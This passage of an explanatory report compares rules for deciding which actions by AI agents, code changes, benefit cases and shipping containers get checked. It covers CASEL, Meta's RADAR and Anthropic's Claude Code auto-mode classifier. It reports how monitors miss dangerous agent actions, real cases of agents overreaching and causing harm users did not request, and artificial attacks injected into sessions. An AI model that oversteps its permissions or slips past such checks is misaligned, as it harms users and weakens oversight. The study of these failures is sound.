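| Let the action go ahead | All actions | 100% | 0 |
| Automated check | All actions | 42% | 1.0 |
| Trial in an isolated copy of the system (a sandbox) | Reversible changes | 15% | 1.6 |
| Human approval | Irreversible changes with high estimated stakes | 4% | 2.2 |

Every rule has the same compute budget, an average of 0.486 per action, enough for an automated check on about half of the actions. The three simple rules rank the actions and give those at the top the strongest response available. A run counts as harmful if at least one action with stakes of 0.45 or more fails. Without any checks, 32.8% of runs were harmful.

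| Ranking rule | Harmful runs | Average harm per run | Actions sent to a person | Runs with no failed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure | 14.75% | 0.184 | 6.9% | 48.8% |
| Stakes | 4.38% | 0.136 | 13.8% | 43.5% |
| Risk (chance of failure × stakes) | 5.82% | 0.120 | 12.6% | 46.3% |
| *CASEL*'s own rule | 7.02% | 0.123 | 8.7% | 47.0% |

Ranking by stakes produced the fewest harmful runs because it sent nearly every irreversible action to a person. It let more small errors through, so ranking by risk resulted in less harm on average. Ranking by chance of failure sent the fewest actions to a person and had the most runs with no failed action, but that last measure counts a failed search and a failed bank transfer as equally bad.

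Counting all errors equally can make a poor rule look good. In the river forecasts that Yu and colleagues studied, one rule sent 93% of the wrong forecasts to review, but it required reviewing three-quarters of all days and cost about twice as much as an automatic rule with no reviewer.

*CASEL*'s own rule is a version of the break-even rule. For each action, it picks the response with the lowest sum of remaining risk and penalties for using compute and interrupting a person. With the main test's settings, an irreversible action with stakes of 0.8 would go ahead if its chance of failure was below about 2.5%, get an automated check up to about 6.4%, and go to a person above that. Ranking by risk sends every such action it selects to a person. *CASEL*'s rule therefore needed about 30% fewer approvals for almost the same average harm, although slightly more of its runs were harmful.

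### Reversibility and running totals

The choice of response mattered as much as the ranking. When *CASEL*'s rule could use only automated checks, harmful runs rose from 7.02% to 15.53% with the same amount of compute. Better targeting could not have helped much. Checking every action automatically took twice as much compute and still left 15.47% of runs harmful, because an automated check misses 42% of failures wherever it is used.

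Reversibility determines which stronger response is possible. An agent can try out a file edit in a sandbox, which takes less effort than asking a person and catches most failures. The simulation has no such trial for an irreversible commitment, so a person has to approve it. The paper attributes most of its gain to matching responses to reversibility. However, its test removed sandboxes and human approval, so it cannot separate the benefit of using them for the right actions from the benefit of having them at all. The rule that ranked actions by chance of failure had all four responses, but 14.75% of its runs were still harmful, so having the responses was not enough without a good ranking.

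*CASEL* also tests a running risk budget. The software adds up the estimated risk of a run's unchecked actions. If the next action would take the total above 0.08, it needs a check, however safe it is. This rule raised the share of harmful runs from 7.02% to 11.82%. Late in a run, it used compute on low-risk actions, which left less for dangerous ones, and the share of actions that reached a person fell from 8.7% to 4.3%. The risk an agent has already taken does not change how much harm a check on its next action can prevent.

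The budget did not reliably cap the harm either. The true risk was higher than the estimate for 54% of the unchecked actions. The budget also did not count harm from actions that were checked and failed anyway, which made up about half of the total harm.

### Recorded failures

Evidence from real outcomes also supports combining the two signals. In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) replayed 824 recorded attempts by an agent based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, at 70 airline customer service tasks. They asked which tasks to test when there is time for only 50 attempts. Each task had an impact score, from 1 for looking something up to 5 for an irreversible action, and they weighted each failure by that score.

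Testing all tasks equally found 24.9% of the impact-weighted failures that a perfect choice of attempts would have found. Favouring tasks with a high observed failure rate found 66.5%, and multiplying that rate by the impact score raised this to 82.1%. A method that also predicted the failure rates of untested tasks from their features reached 86.1%. The advantage over equal testing shrinks with a larger budget. With 700 attempts, equal testing found 81%.

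Failure rates were a much better guide here than in *CASEL*, probably because they varied so much. The agent never failed at 24 of the 70 tasks, while the impact scores differed at most fivefold. In the example of the 10,000 payments, the amounts differ 2,000-fold, so stakes would be the better guide if staff could use only one.

The replay may overstate how well the adaptive rules perform. It counts every repeated failure at the same task, so a rule can score well by rerunning tasks already known to be likely to fail. A human reviewer would usually learn more from finding a new problem.

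### Errors that a reviewer can fix

Finding an error prevents harm only if someone can act on it. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, built a test with 720 answers about financial reports and scientific claims. Half the answers were wrong, and the budget allowed 144 reviews. One ranking used only the chance that an answer was wrong, while the other multiplied this chance by the error's severity and by how easily a reviewer could correct it.

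Both rankings found about 144 of the 360 wrong answers, the most that the budget allowed. But the available evidence was enough to correct only about 43 of the errors that the first ranking found, compared with 102 for the second.

The second ranking achieved this by favouring errors that are easy to correct, such as a wrong number that the reviewer can check in a table. It never selected an answer that overstated the scope of a finding. It left 67% of the errors unreviewed, weighted by severity, compared with 55% for the simpler ranking. Park and colleagues set the severity and ease of correction by hand for each type of error and gave no credit for withholding a wrong answer. A reviewer can often withhold a wrong answer without knowing the right one, so the simpler ranking may be more useful in practice than its 43 corrections suggest.

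### Where to look within a case

From October 2027, US states will have to cover part of the cost of food benefits if their payment error rate, which counts both overpayments and underpayments, is 6% or more. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* simulates staff reviews before benefits go out, using federal audit records of where the errors in each case were. It compares two kinds of guidance for reviewers.

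Staff use a risk score, here the predicted chance that a case contains an error, to decide which cases to open first. They then search chosen parts of the case, such as earned income or housing costs. The simulation assumes that each part takes ten minutes to search and that staff fix any errors in it half of the time. An AI flag instead points to a specific discrepancy, such as a wage that does not match the payslip. Checking a flag takes five minutes, and staff fix 80% of the real errors.

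Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at 6% or above, reviews guided by risk scores alone could bring 25 below the threshold, compared with 19 for AI flags alone and 26 for the two together. Where scores alone and the combination both succeeded, using scores alone cost a median of about seven times as much.

Better scores narrowed this gap but did not close it. The original model ranked a case with an error above one without an error about 77% of the time. With hypothetical scores that got this order right 95% of the time, review guided by scores alone still cost 4.0 to 4.7 times as much. Even when the scores showed exactly which cases contained errors, it cost 3.0 times as much.

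Knowing where to look within a case can save more time than a better ranking of cases. Suppose staff know that a case contains an error in one of four parts. Searching all four takes 40 minutes and succeeds half the time, so each correction takes 80 minutes on average. If staff knew which part to search, a correction would take 20 minutes. With flags, a correction takes about eight minutes, because 80% of flags are real and staff fix 80% of those.

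The drop from 20 minutes to eight depends on the assumption that flags make checks faster and more successful. Raising the simulated success rate of an ordinary search from 50% to 80% reduced the cost difference from sevenfold to 2.8-fold. No AI read any case files. Instead, the simulation generated flags from errors that auditors had recorded, and it assumed that AI would miss errors that leave no trace in the documents, such as income from an undisclosed job. Ordinary searches can find some of these errors, which is why flags alone were not enough in eight of the 27 jurisdictions.

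In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) ask a similar question about peer review: if an AI has assessed ten aspects of a paper, which should a person also assess? They used 3,408 submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference. The AI could not replace the reviewers because, when asked for a verdict, GPT-5-mini recommended accepting 96% of the papers the conference had rejected.

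For each aspect, their rule multiplies how much the human judgement matters to the paper's overall score by how much of that judgement remains unpredictable once the AI's assessment is known. This unpredictability is different from the size of the disagreement between the AI and people. If an AI always rates clarity two points too high, subtracting two points gives the human rating, so asking a person adds nothing. But if it gives every paper the same rating for originality, that rating doesn't help predict a person's, so asking a person adds a lot.

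With human input on three aspects, a statistical model predicted the average reviewer score to within 0.475 points on a ten-point scale. This was about as accurate as with human input on all ten aspects (0.481) and much more accurate than with the AI's assessments alone (about 0.70). Choosing aspects by importance alone was often worse than choosing at random, and choosing those with the largest predicted disagreement also did worse than the combined rule.

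The rule selected the same three aspects for every paper: the evidence for the claims, originality and significance. A conference could therefore use a fixed list. The rule never selected ethics. Fewer than 4% of reviews mentioned it, so human judgements on it hardly varied between papers, and the rule can only detect the value of an aspect if judgements on it vary. Ethical review may still matter a great deal, so Tan and colleagues recommend that people always assess aspects like this and fully review a random share of papers.

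The study overstates what a conference would gain. An AI extracted the human judgements from the same reviews that produced the scores, although the results were similar when the judgements and scores came from different reviewers. Decisions that match past scores can also still be wrong, and a reviewer who comments on only three aspects still has to read the paper.

The timing of a check can matter in the same way. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), a coding agent solved 76.6% of its tasks with automated checks on 4% of its steps, all in the final phase, and 75.0% with a check on every fifth step.

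### Assumptions about reviewers

In these studies, the chance of an error alone was not enough to decide what people should review. Adding the stakes, the ease of correction or the location of the likely error improved the results, at least on the measure each study was designed around. But none of them observed people reviewing AI work under one rule and then under another.

In *CASEL*, the estimated stakes are the true stakes plus random noise, but real estimates can be wrong in the same direction for a whole class of actions. When the researchers halved all the estimated stakes, harmful runs under *CASEL*'s rule rose to 18.8%, still below the 25.9% under ranking by chance of failure.

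The effectiveness of each response is also an assumption, and the figure for human approval looks far too optimistic. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised a simulated agent. Those who had to decide on every action approved 40% of the actions that went beyond what the user had asked for. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with 80 people, participants approved 55% of unsafe requests when they saw a conventional prompt, and 24% even with the best display, which described the combined effect of the agent's steps.

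If approval left 40% of failures in place instead of 4%, it would barely improve on the automated check, which leaves 42% and costs less than half as much. Ranking by stakes would then lose most of its advantage because it relies heavily on sending irreversible actions to people. *CASEL* tests a case where every response is half as effective. The share of harmful runs under its own rule tripled to 21.0%, only about three percentage points below the rate for ranking by chance of failure.

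*CASEL* also assumes that reviewers are as careful with the last approval of the day as with the first. In the simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, a reviewer is fully reliable for the first 25 reviews and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each additional review. When this reviewer saw 64% of the agent's actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through, rising to 57% when the reviewer saw every action. That fatigue curve is invented too, but if real reviewers tire in a similar way, *CASEL*'s rule could be safer than ranking by risk, which sends 45% more actions to people.

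## Sorting AI-written code and agent commands by risk

Meta and Anthropic both use software to decide which AI work a person should check. Meta sorts changes to its code, and Anthropic sorts the commands its coding agent tries to run. These systems handle real work at a large scale, so they provide evidence that the simulations in the previous section could not. But both companies were evaluating their own tools.

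### Predicting which code changes cause incidents

Meta's developers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it. In one year, the average change that a person added to the codebase more than doubled in length, and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) attributes over 80% of the rise in the number of changes to AI agents. Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

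Meta ranks code changes, which it calls diffs, by their *Diff Risk Score*. The score estimates how likely a change is to cause a production incident, a serious fault that affects users. Adams and colleagues illustrate the goal with a score that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Flagging 10% at random would catch only 10% of them.

An earlier test found a lower catch rate. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) compared several versions of the score on 181,052 changes from 2023, of which 305, or about one in 600, had caused incidents.

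| Changes flagged | Incident-causing changes caught by the older formula | Caught by the best language model |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% |
| Riskiest 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% |
| Riskiest 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% |

The older formula uses about a dozen facts, such as how many files the change touches, how experienced the author is and whether the same file has been involved in an incident before. The code is not one of its inputs, so it might flag a change that only adds comments. The language model does process the code. Meta trained it on past changes labelled 1 if they had caused an incident and 0 if they had not. A new change's score is the probability the model assigns to the label 1.

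Most flagged changes are still harmless. The riskiest 10% in the test contained about 18,100 changes, and 129 of them, or one in 140, caused incidents. Among the other 90%, the rate was about one in 930. It is therefore much better to review the flagged changes first, although more of the incidents came from the unflagged ones.

The test also counted every incident equally. A high score means an incident is likely, but the incident could be anything from a brief fault in one feature to a worldwide outage.

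Meta first used the score to relax "code freezes", periods such as the holiday shopping season when some teams stopped changing their code to avoid incidents. During one major event in 2024, engineers made more than 10,000 lower-risk changes that a freeze would have blocked, and Meta describes the impact on production as minimal.

### From eligibility to automatic landing

Meta now also uses the score to let some changes skip human review. Its system, RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), puts each change through a series of checks. Changes that pass every check "land", meaning they become part of the shared codebase, and the rest go to a person.

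RADAR first checks where the change came from. Many AI-written changes come from a tool called RACER, in which an agent follows prewritten instructions (a "runbook") for a routine job such as removing unused code. A runbook qualifies only if its changes caused no production incidents in the past 60 days and people rarely rejected or reverted them. Each runbook has a daily limit of between 10 and 2,000 changes, to restrict how many bad changes a faulty one can make.

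Fixed rules then exclude certain kinds of code, including open-source code and code subject to financial reporting controls. Next, RADAR compares the change's risk score with a threshold that depends on the source.

| Source of the change | Default risk score needed | Does an AI reviewer read each change? |
|---|---|---|
| Approved RACER runbook | Safest 50% | Yes |
| Other AI tools | Safest 20% | Yes |
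| Person | Safest 5% | Yes |
| Tool that applies a fixed rule without AI | None | No, because people approved the rule itself |

The AI reviewer looks for signs of danger, such as logic errors and security weaknesses, and for signs that the change is harmless, such as edits that affect only formatting. It can approve the change only if it finds no danger and rates its confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher. An approved AI-written change lands after a delay, during which a person can reject it.

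The default threshold is stricter for people than for AI tools. Adams and colleagues do not explain why, but the reason may be that a runbook repeats one narrow job and has a track record, while a person may change almost anything. If a person's change passes, it can land immediately and be reviewed by a human afterwards. If it also passes a stricter set of checks, it can skip that review.

Each part of the company can adjust the thresholds. One part has in effect turned off the risk score for automated changes and relies on the AI reviewer instead.

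### Why RADAR's changes cause few incidents

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 of them. Engineers reverted the changes it reviewed one-third as often as other changes, and production incidents were one-fiftieth as common.

RADAR picks changes that were unlikely to cause trouble anyway, so these figures do not show that skipping human review is safe. In the 2023 data, the safer half of the changes caused only 11.5% of the incidents. A system that approved that half without further checks would have had about one-eighth the incident rate of the other half. RADAR also excludes sensitive code and any runbook with a recent incident, which should widen the gap. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random.

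The rates are also per change reviewed, including changes that RADAR did not land. A change that never lands cannot cause an incident, so the rates per landed change could be up to 1.6 times as high.

Adams and colleagues write in a footnote that experts examined every incident and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have detected any of them. This evidence is relevant to whether human review would have helped, but the experts worked for the company and knew how each case had turned out.

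A randomised comparison of incident rates would need an enormous number of changes. If other changes still cause incidents at the 2023 rate, RADAR's changes cause about one incident per 30,000 changes. Meta could send 100,000 approved changes to people and let another 100,000 land automatically, and still expect only three or four incidents in each group. It would be more practical to have people review a random sample of approved changes and count the defects they find. Adams and colleagues do not describe a floor rate for such reviews.

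It is also unclear how loose the threshold can safely be. Meta raised it from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, and Adams and colleagues say safety did not suffer. But they give revert and incident rates only for RADAR's changes as a whole, so readers cannot compare the rates before and after the increase.

Median review time was 35% shorter for RADAR's changes than for changes reviewed by people. This should leave reviewers more time for riskier code, but the paper does not measure whether they found more problems there.

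### An extra reviewer for the riskiest changes

Meta has also tested adding reviewers to high-risk changes. In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues (2026) ran a five-week randomised trial on 15,794 changes with risk scores in the top 5%. About half went through ordinary review. For the other half, software assigned an additional reviewer who knew the relevant code or had worked with the change's author.

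A warning appeared if the author tried to land one of these changes while it was still high-risk and no recommended reviewer had approved it. The author could get that approval, make the change easier to undo, or give a reason and land it anyway.

| Outcome | Relative difference with the extra reviewer |
|---|---|
| Changes that authors abandoned | +13.1% |
| Changes whose final score was below the high-risk threshold | +9.6% |
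| Long comments from reviewers | +9.0% |
| All comments from reviewers | +6.2% |
| Versions of each change | +4.9% |
| Time that reviewers spent looking at the change | +1.0% |
| Time from first publication to landing | +0.45% |

All these differences were statistically significant, and because Meta assigned the changes at random, the new procedure probably caused them. The differences are relative, so a 13.1% rise could mean that abandonments went from 10% to 11.3% of changes. Reviewers' total viewing time rose by only 1%, which is surprising because an extra person was supposed to read each change. The trial cannot separate the effect of the reviewer from that of the warning.

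The trial did not measure incidents. Paraspatki and colleagues point out that comments do not directly measure whether review prevents defects, and that a lower risk score is only a model's output. An author might rework a change to lower its score and clear the warning without making the code safer.

Even if the trial had measured incidents, it could have detected only a large effect. At the rate in the 2023 data, each group would contain about 70 changes that caused incidents. The extra reviewer would have to prevent roughly 30% of these for the difference to be statistically significant.

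Engineers had complained that the first method of choosing the extra reviewer often picked people who did not know the code, so a second randomised trial tested a revised method. It covered 5,372 changes in the riskiest 2.5%. Reviewers chosen by the revised method made 9.9% more comments and accepted 7.8% more changes, but how often the final risk score fell below the threshold did not differ significantly.

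### How Claude Code screens commands

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. It used to ask the user to approve most of these actions. In *auto mode*, a second AI model, the classifier, decides whether an action can go ahead. Auto mode began as a research preview, announced in Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation, most sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor now start in auto mode on every plan.

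Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers of actions. Reading and searching files needs no check because it changes nothing. Edits to files inside the project also need no check, since version control can undo them. The classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. The tiers are a rough version of the reversibility ratings discussed earlier.

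The classifier is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Its default rules block mass deletion of cloud storage, changes to live systems, sending sensitive data to outsiders, and merging code changes that no person has approved.

An action that would normally be blocked can go ahead if the user specifically asked for it. The classifier therefore receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. It does not receive the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to get a dangerous action approved.

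The classifier works in two stages. A fast first check returns only yes or no and leans toward blocking. If it flags an action, the model reconsiders it with more careful reasoning. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far.

| Version | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
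| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage cuts mistaken blocks from 850 to 40 per 10,000 actions, but lets more dangerous actions through. In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases and an early version of the classifier, so the current rate may be quite different.

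When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

### A test with 1,053 people

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the classifier with people. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. At one point in each session, the software replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the request did not run anything dangerous.

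The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89.0%), including 800 that testers had approved. The testers blocked only six commands that the classifier had allowed, so requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

These testers did much worse than participants in the experiments by Yan and by Hossain and colleagues, who blocked 60% and 45% of unsafe actions, respectively, when they had to approve requests in the usual way. One possible reason is that Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous request among many routine ones. They also had less to lose than a developer whose own files are at risk, so the test may understate how careful real users are.

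Testers became less careful as the session went on, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Some of this drop may reflect differences between testers, since those who clicked through requests quickly would also have seen more of them. The classifier's block rate stayed the same.

Anthropic was testing its own product on the kind of commands the product is meant to stop. An outside company, Apollo Research, inserted artificial attacks into recordings of real coding sessions. After Anthropic improved the classifier in response, the classifier's miss rate on such attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Some of the attacks in the second test were new to Anthropic, so the improvement was probably not limited to the examples it had studied.

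Without auto mode, users often skip review entirely. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks off, and about half of active command-line users had written rules that approved some shell commands in advance. Anthropic says the classifier is a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip the checks, but arguably a step backwards for those who carefully read every request.

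### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10. A reversible action on the user's own computer, such as overwriting a scratch file, scored 0. Deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. The model separately graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

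Among the flagged sessions in which users approved actions themselves, 6.3% contained harm of 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode.

The scale shows whether the failures were serious, which a count of blocked commands cannot do. But users chose their mode, and those working on live systems may have preferred to approve actions themselves. Their sessions would then contain more serious harm even if both kinds of review worked equally well.

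The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious unrequested harm in flagged sessions would affect 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, reversing the order. Anthropic does not report how often its systems flagged each kind of session.

### Asking people about fewer things

Claude Code users reject 3% of requests to approve a single action, but 39% of the plans the agent presents before it starts work. This suggests that people pay more attention to plans, each of which can cover dozens of commands.

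But the two rates do not measure how well people catch danger. Most individual commands are safe, so 3% may be close to the right rejection rate. Users may also reject a harmless plan because they want something different. A plan to tidy up a project may not mention the command that deletes the wrong files.

People can also review the finished code instead of each command. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' proposed changes to open-source projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Reviewers made 22% fewer comments on specific lines in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first.

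Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers were not just becoming more lenient toward everyone. Approval of AI changes also rose with a reviewer's experience rather than with the date. The follow-up study *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) finds similar trends for two agents, Copilot and Devin. But neither study measured whether the agents' code got better. If it did, even attentive reviewers would have approved more of it and found less to comment on.

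If people do become less careful with each review, sending them more cases can lower the share of dangerous ones they catch. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions and a filter picks out 50 that include all the dangerous ones. At the rates in Anthropic's test, a person who saw only those 50 would block roughly 17% of the dangerous actions. A person who saw all 100 in their original order would block about 17% of those in the first half and 5% in the second, or 11% overall.

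*Oversight Has a Capacity* simulates a reviewer overseeing 125 actions by a coding agent, many of them deliberately hard to judge. A language model rates how dangerous each action is, and the reviewer checks those rated above a threshold. The results depend on how many reviews the reviewer can do before starting to tire.

| Reviews before reliability falls | Best share of actions to send to a person | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | If the person sees everything |
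|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The best share of actions to send to a person is well below 100% in every row, as the invented fatigue curve implies. It is still high because the filter separates safe from dangerous actions poorly in this difficult set. A better filter could send far fewer actions to a person without missing more dangerous ones.

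The paper also finds that what counts as dangerous is open to dispute. Three AI models playing reviewers with different attitudes labelled the same 125 actions. The cautious reviewer rated 45 safe, and the pragmatic one rated 87 safe. An organisation must decide how much risk it will accept before it can judge whether its filter sends people too many cases.

Anthropic reserves human review for a small set of cases, and it still advises users to check high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, even though its testers missed most of the dangerous commands. The advice makes sense if people are more careful when they have only a few important decisions to make, but the test did not measure review under those conditions.

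## Shipping containers: targeted inspection against scanning everything

For two decades, US customs has faced a choice between checking selected shipping containers and checking all of them. Its officers use a risk score to decide which containers to inspect. In 2007, Congress required every US-bound container to be scanned before it left a foreign port. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has published reports on both approaches since 2004.

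### How officers choose a container

The agency, US Customs and Border Protection, looks above all for nuclear and radiological weapons, but also for drugs, stowaways and other contraband. It starts selecting containers before they are on the ship. Carriers send it the cargo manifest at least 24 hours before loading, and importers add ten details, such as the country of origin. Carriers later report where each container sits on the ship.

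Software called the Automated Targeting System compares this information with intelligence and law enforcement records. It applies weighted rules to give the shipment a risk score (GAO, *Supply Chain Security*, 2012). According to *Maritime Security* (Grover, 2016), the software updates the score as new details arrive and puts every high-risk shipment on hold, and an officer then investigates and either orders an examination or waives it. The officer might waive it if, for example, the shipper's name matches one on a terrorist watch list but turns out to belong to someone else.

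In fiscal years 2009 to 2013, an average of 11.6 million container shipments arrived each year, and the software rated fewer than 1% of them high-risk. Customs examined the vast majority of the high-risk shipments. But officers applied the criteria for waiving examinations inconsistently and sometimes recorded the wrong reasons, so Customs could not tell whether they were using waivers sparingly. It issued new rules in December 2015.

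Much of this work happens abroad. US officers worked with local customs staff at 61 foreign ports in September 2024, according to GAO's *Maritime Cargo Security* (2025). They ask the local staff to scan a suspicious container with a radiation detector or an imaging machine, which uses X-rays or gamma rays to show the contents. If the scan suggests a weapon or other contraband, they ask the staff to open the container. If the local staff refuse, the US officers can either forbid the carrier to load the container or have it inspected on arrival.

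US customs runs a quick radiation check on nearly every shipping container and reserves imaging and searches for a small, targeted share. By August 2014, more than 99% of containerised sea cargo went through a radiation detector at the US port of arrival. The detector can miss radioactive material inside heavy shielding, though an image may reveal the shielding.

A nuclear weapon would be catastrophic in any container, so the score mainly has to estimate how likely each container is to hold one. If the potential stakes are about the same for every container, examining 1% of them gives a value coverage of only about 1%. The argument for targeting is that the 1% selected by score account for much more than 1% of the risk. Nobody can calculate this risk coverage directly, because no container is known to have carried such a weapon.

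### A law that required full scanning

The SAFE Port Act of October 2006 required a pilot at three foreign ports and called for full scanning as soon as feasible. In August 2007, before the pilot had started, Congress passed the Implementing Recommendations of the 9/11 Commission Act, which set a deadline of July 2012. After that, the United States would turn away any container that had not been scanned for radiation and imaged before loading.

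GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2009) points out that the law did not specify who would do the scanning or who would pay for it. The law let the Department of Homeland Security, which includes customs, extend the deadline if at least two of six conditions applied, one of which was that scanning would significantly disrupt trade.

Full scanning has the advantage of not depending on the risk score. Every container would pass through the same machines, including a trusted importer's container with a weapon inside. Targeting depends on information that importers and carriers supply, and smugglers can adapt to its rules.

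Targeting also needs regular updating. Grover reports that customs had not regularly assessed the risk of foreign ports since 2005. When GAO applied customs' risk model to shipments from 2012, it found no US officers at about half of the high-risk foreign ports. About a fifth of the ports with officers were lower-risk.

The main argument for targeting is that analysts have limited time, and an image adds little unless someone studies it. Caldwell (2008), in *Supply Chain Security*, warned that full scanning would require more officers to review the results. If an officer spent three minutes on each image, reviewing the 9.8 million containers that arrived in fiscal year 2008 would take 490,000 hours, a year's work for about 270 officers at 1,800 hours each. If 2% of the images looked suspicious, 196,000 containers would need further inspection, far more than the number of shipments customs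 usually rates high-risk in a year.

### The pilot ports

Customs reached agreements with seven ports, and scanning began at five of them.

| Port | US-bound containers, fiscal 2008 | Average share imaged during the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Qasim, Pakistan | 29,191 | 86% |
| Puerto Cortes, Honduras | 188,438 | 78% |
| Southampton, UK | 20,687 | 56% |
| Hong Kong | 894,080 | 3% |
| Busan, South Korea | 720,582 | 5% |

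No port scanned everything, and neither of the two large ports sustained a rate above 5%. If each port had kept up its rate for all of 2008, the pilot would have imaged about 13% of the five ports' US-bound containers. The average of the five rates is higher, at 46%, because it counts each port equally regardless of volume.

The rates at Hong Kong and Busan were low partly because of the terms on which the ports took part. Each allowed scanning at only one terminal, out of nine in Hong Kong and eight in Busan, and drivers could decline to go through the imaging machine. US officers had already rated most of the containers scanned there as high-risk. The pilot therefore never tested full scanning across a large port.

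Any such test would have had to handle containers that arrive on one ship and leave on another. These containers do not pass through the port's gate on a truck, and there is little time to reach them between ships. They made up about 50% of US-bound containers at Hong Kong, 87% at Singapore and 99% at Salalah in Oman. Singapore and the United States called off their pilot before scanning began, and Salalah postponed its pilot.

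The smaller ports had practical problems too. Southampton's terminal operator paid about $60 per container to put rail cargo on trucks for scanning until April 2008. Rain disabled a radiation detector there and reduced scanning for two weeks. Extreme heat caused equipment problems at Qasim.

Some images were too blurred to be of much use because trucks drove through the machines too fast, and one image left out a third of the container. At the three pilot ports that GAO visited, officers also reviewed scans without the targeting information, because containers were scanned before carriers had to submit their data. An officer who does not know that a container is supposed to hold furniture is less likely to question a dense block of metal inside it.

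At Southampton, scanning every container may have weakened the inspection of suspicious ones. British customs assigned 12 officers to the pilot but withdrew them after six months, because the work kept them from duties such as detecting drugs. US officers then found it harder to get suspicious containers opened. GAO cautions that this might not happen under a permanent programme.

### Costs and objections

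The US government had spent about $100 million on the pilot by June 2009. Customs estimated that full scanning would take about 2,100 lanes at $9.7 million each, or roughly $20 billion. One option before the Secretary of Homeland Security was to scan at 70 ports that together shipped more than 90% of US-bound containers. Customs estimated that scanning at 70 ports would cost $1.6 billion if the US government paid.

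If both estimates were right, covering the last tenth of containers would cost far more than covering the other nine-tenths. But the estimates may rest on different assumptions, and customs acknowledged that neither followed its department's guidelines.

The break-even rule can estimate how effective the scanners would have to be. If the $20 billion of equipment lasts ten years, it costs $2 billion a year before staff, repairs and delays. Published estimates of the cost of an attack on a US port range from $58 billion to $1 trillion. At $58 billion, scanning would have to reduce the annual chance of an attack by 3.4 percentage points to pay for itself. At $1 trillion, a reduction of 0.2 points would be enough. If the chance of an attack is already below 0.2% a year, full scanning could not pay for itself through prevented attacks, even at the $1 trillion estimate.

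GAO recommended that customs compare the costs and benefits of full scanning with those of the alternatives. Customs replied that it had no money for the study, and in 2013 GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented. The government had therefore not shown that full scanning was worth its cost or that targeting was the better choice.

Trading partners objected to the full-scanning requirement. In June 2008, the members of the World Customs Organization unanimously endorsed a resolution that warned of delays and congested ports, with the United States abstaining. The European Parliament called for repeal. European officials said they might demand scans of American exports in return, which US ports would have struggled to provide. Foreign officials also argued that full scanning was inconsistent with the international security standards that the United States had helped write, which called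 for risk-based selection.

Full scanning could also remove a reward for good security. Companies that let customs check their security practices generally face fewer inspections in return. Of six such companies that GAO interviewed, three said companies would have less reason to join or stay in the partnership if customs scanned everyone's containers.

### Repeated extensions

The Secretary of Homeland Security extended the deadline by two years in 2012, 2014 and 2016. In 2014, the Secretary called full compliance "highly improbable, hugely expensive" and a poor use of taxpayers' money. In the 2016 letter, the Secretary was more conciliatory and committed the department to work toward full scanning and seek solutions from private companies. By then, the pilot had shrunk to one port.

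The 2016 extension ran until July 2018. Unless Congress changed the law, the department would have needed to extend the deadline every two years, including in July 2026, to keep it on hold in December 2026. Grover's testimony is too early to confirm any of these later extensions. In January 2025, GAO still described a targeted system, in which US officers abroad request scans of selected containers.

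### Random checks of low-risk containers

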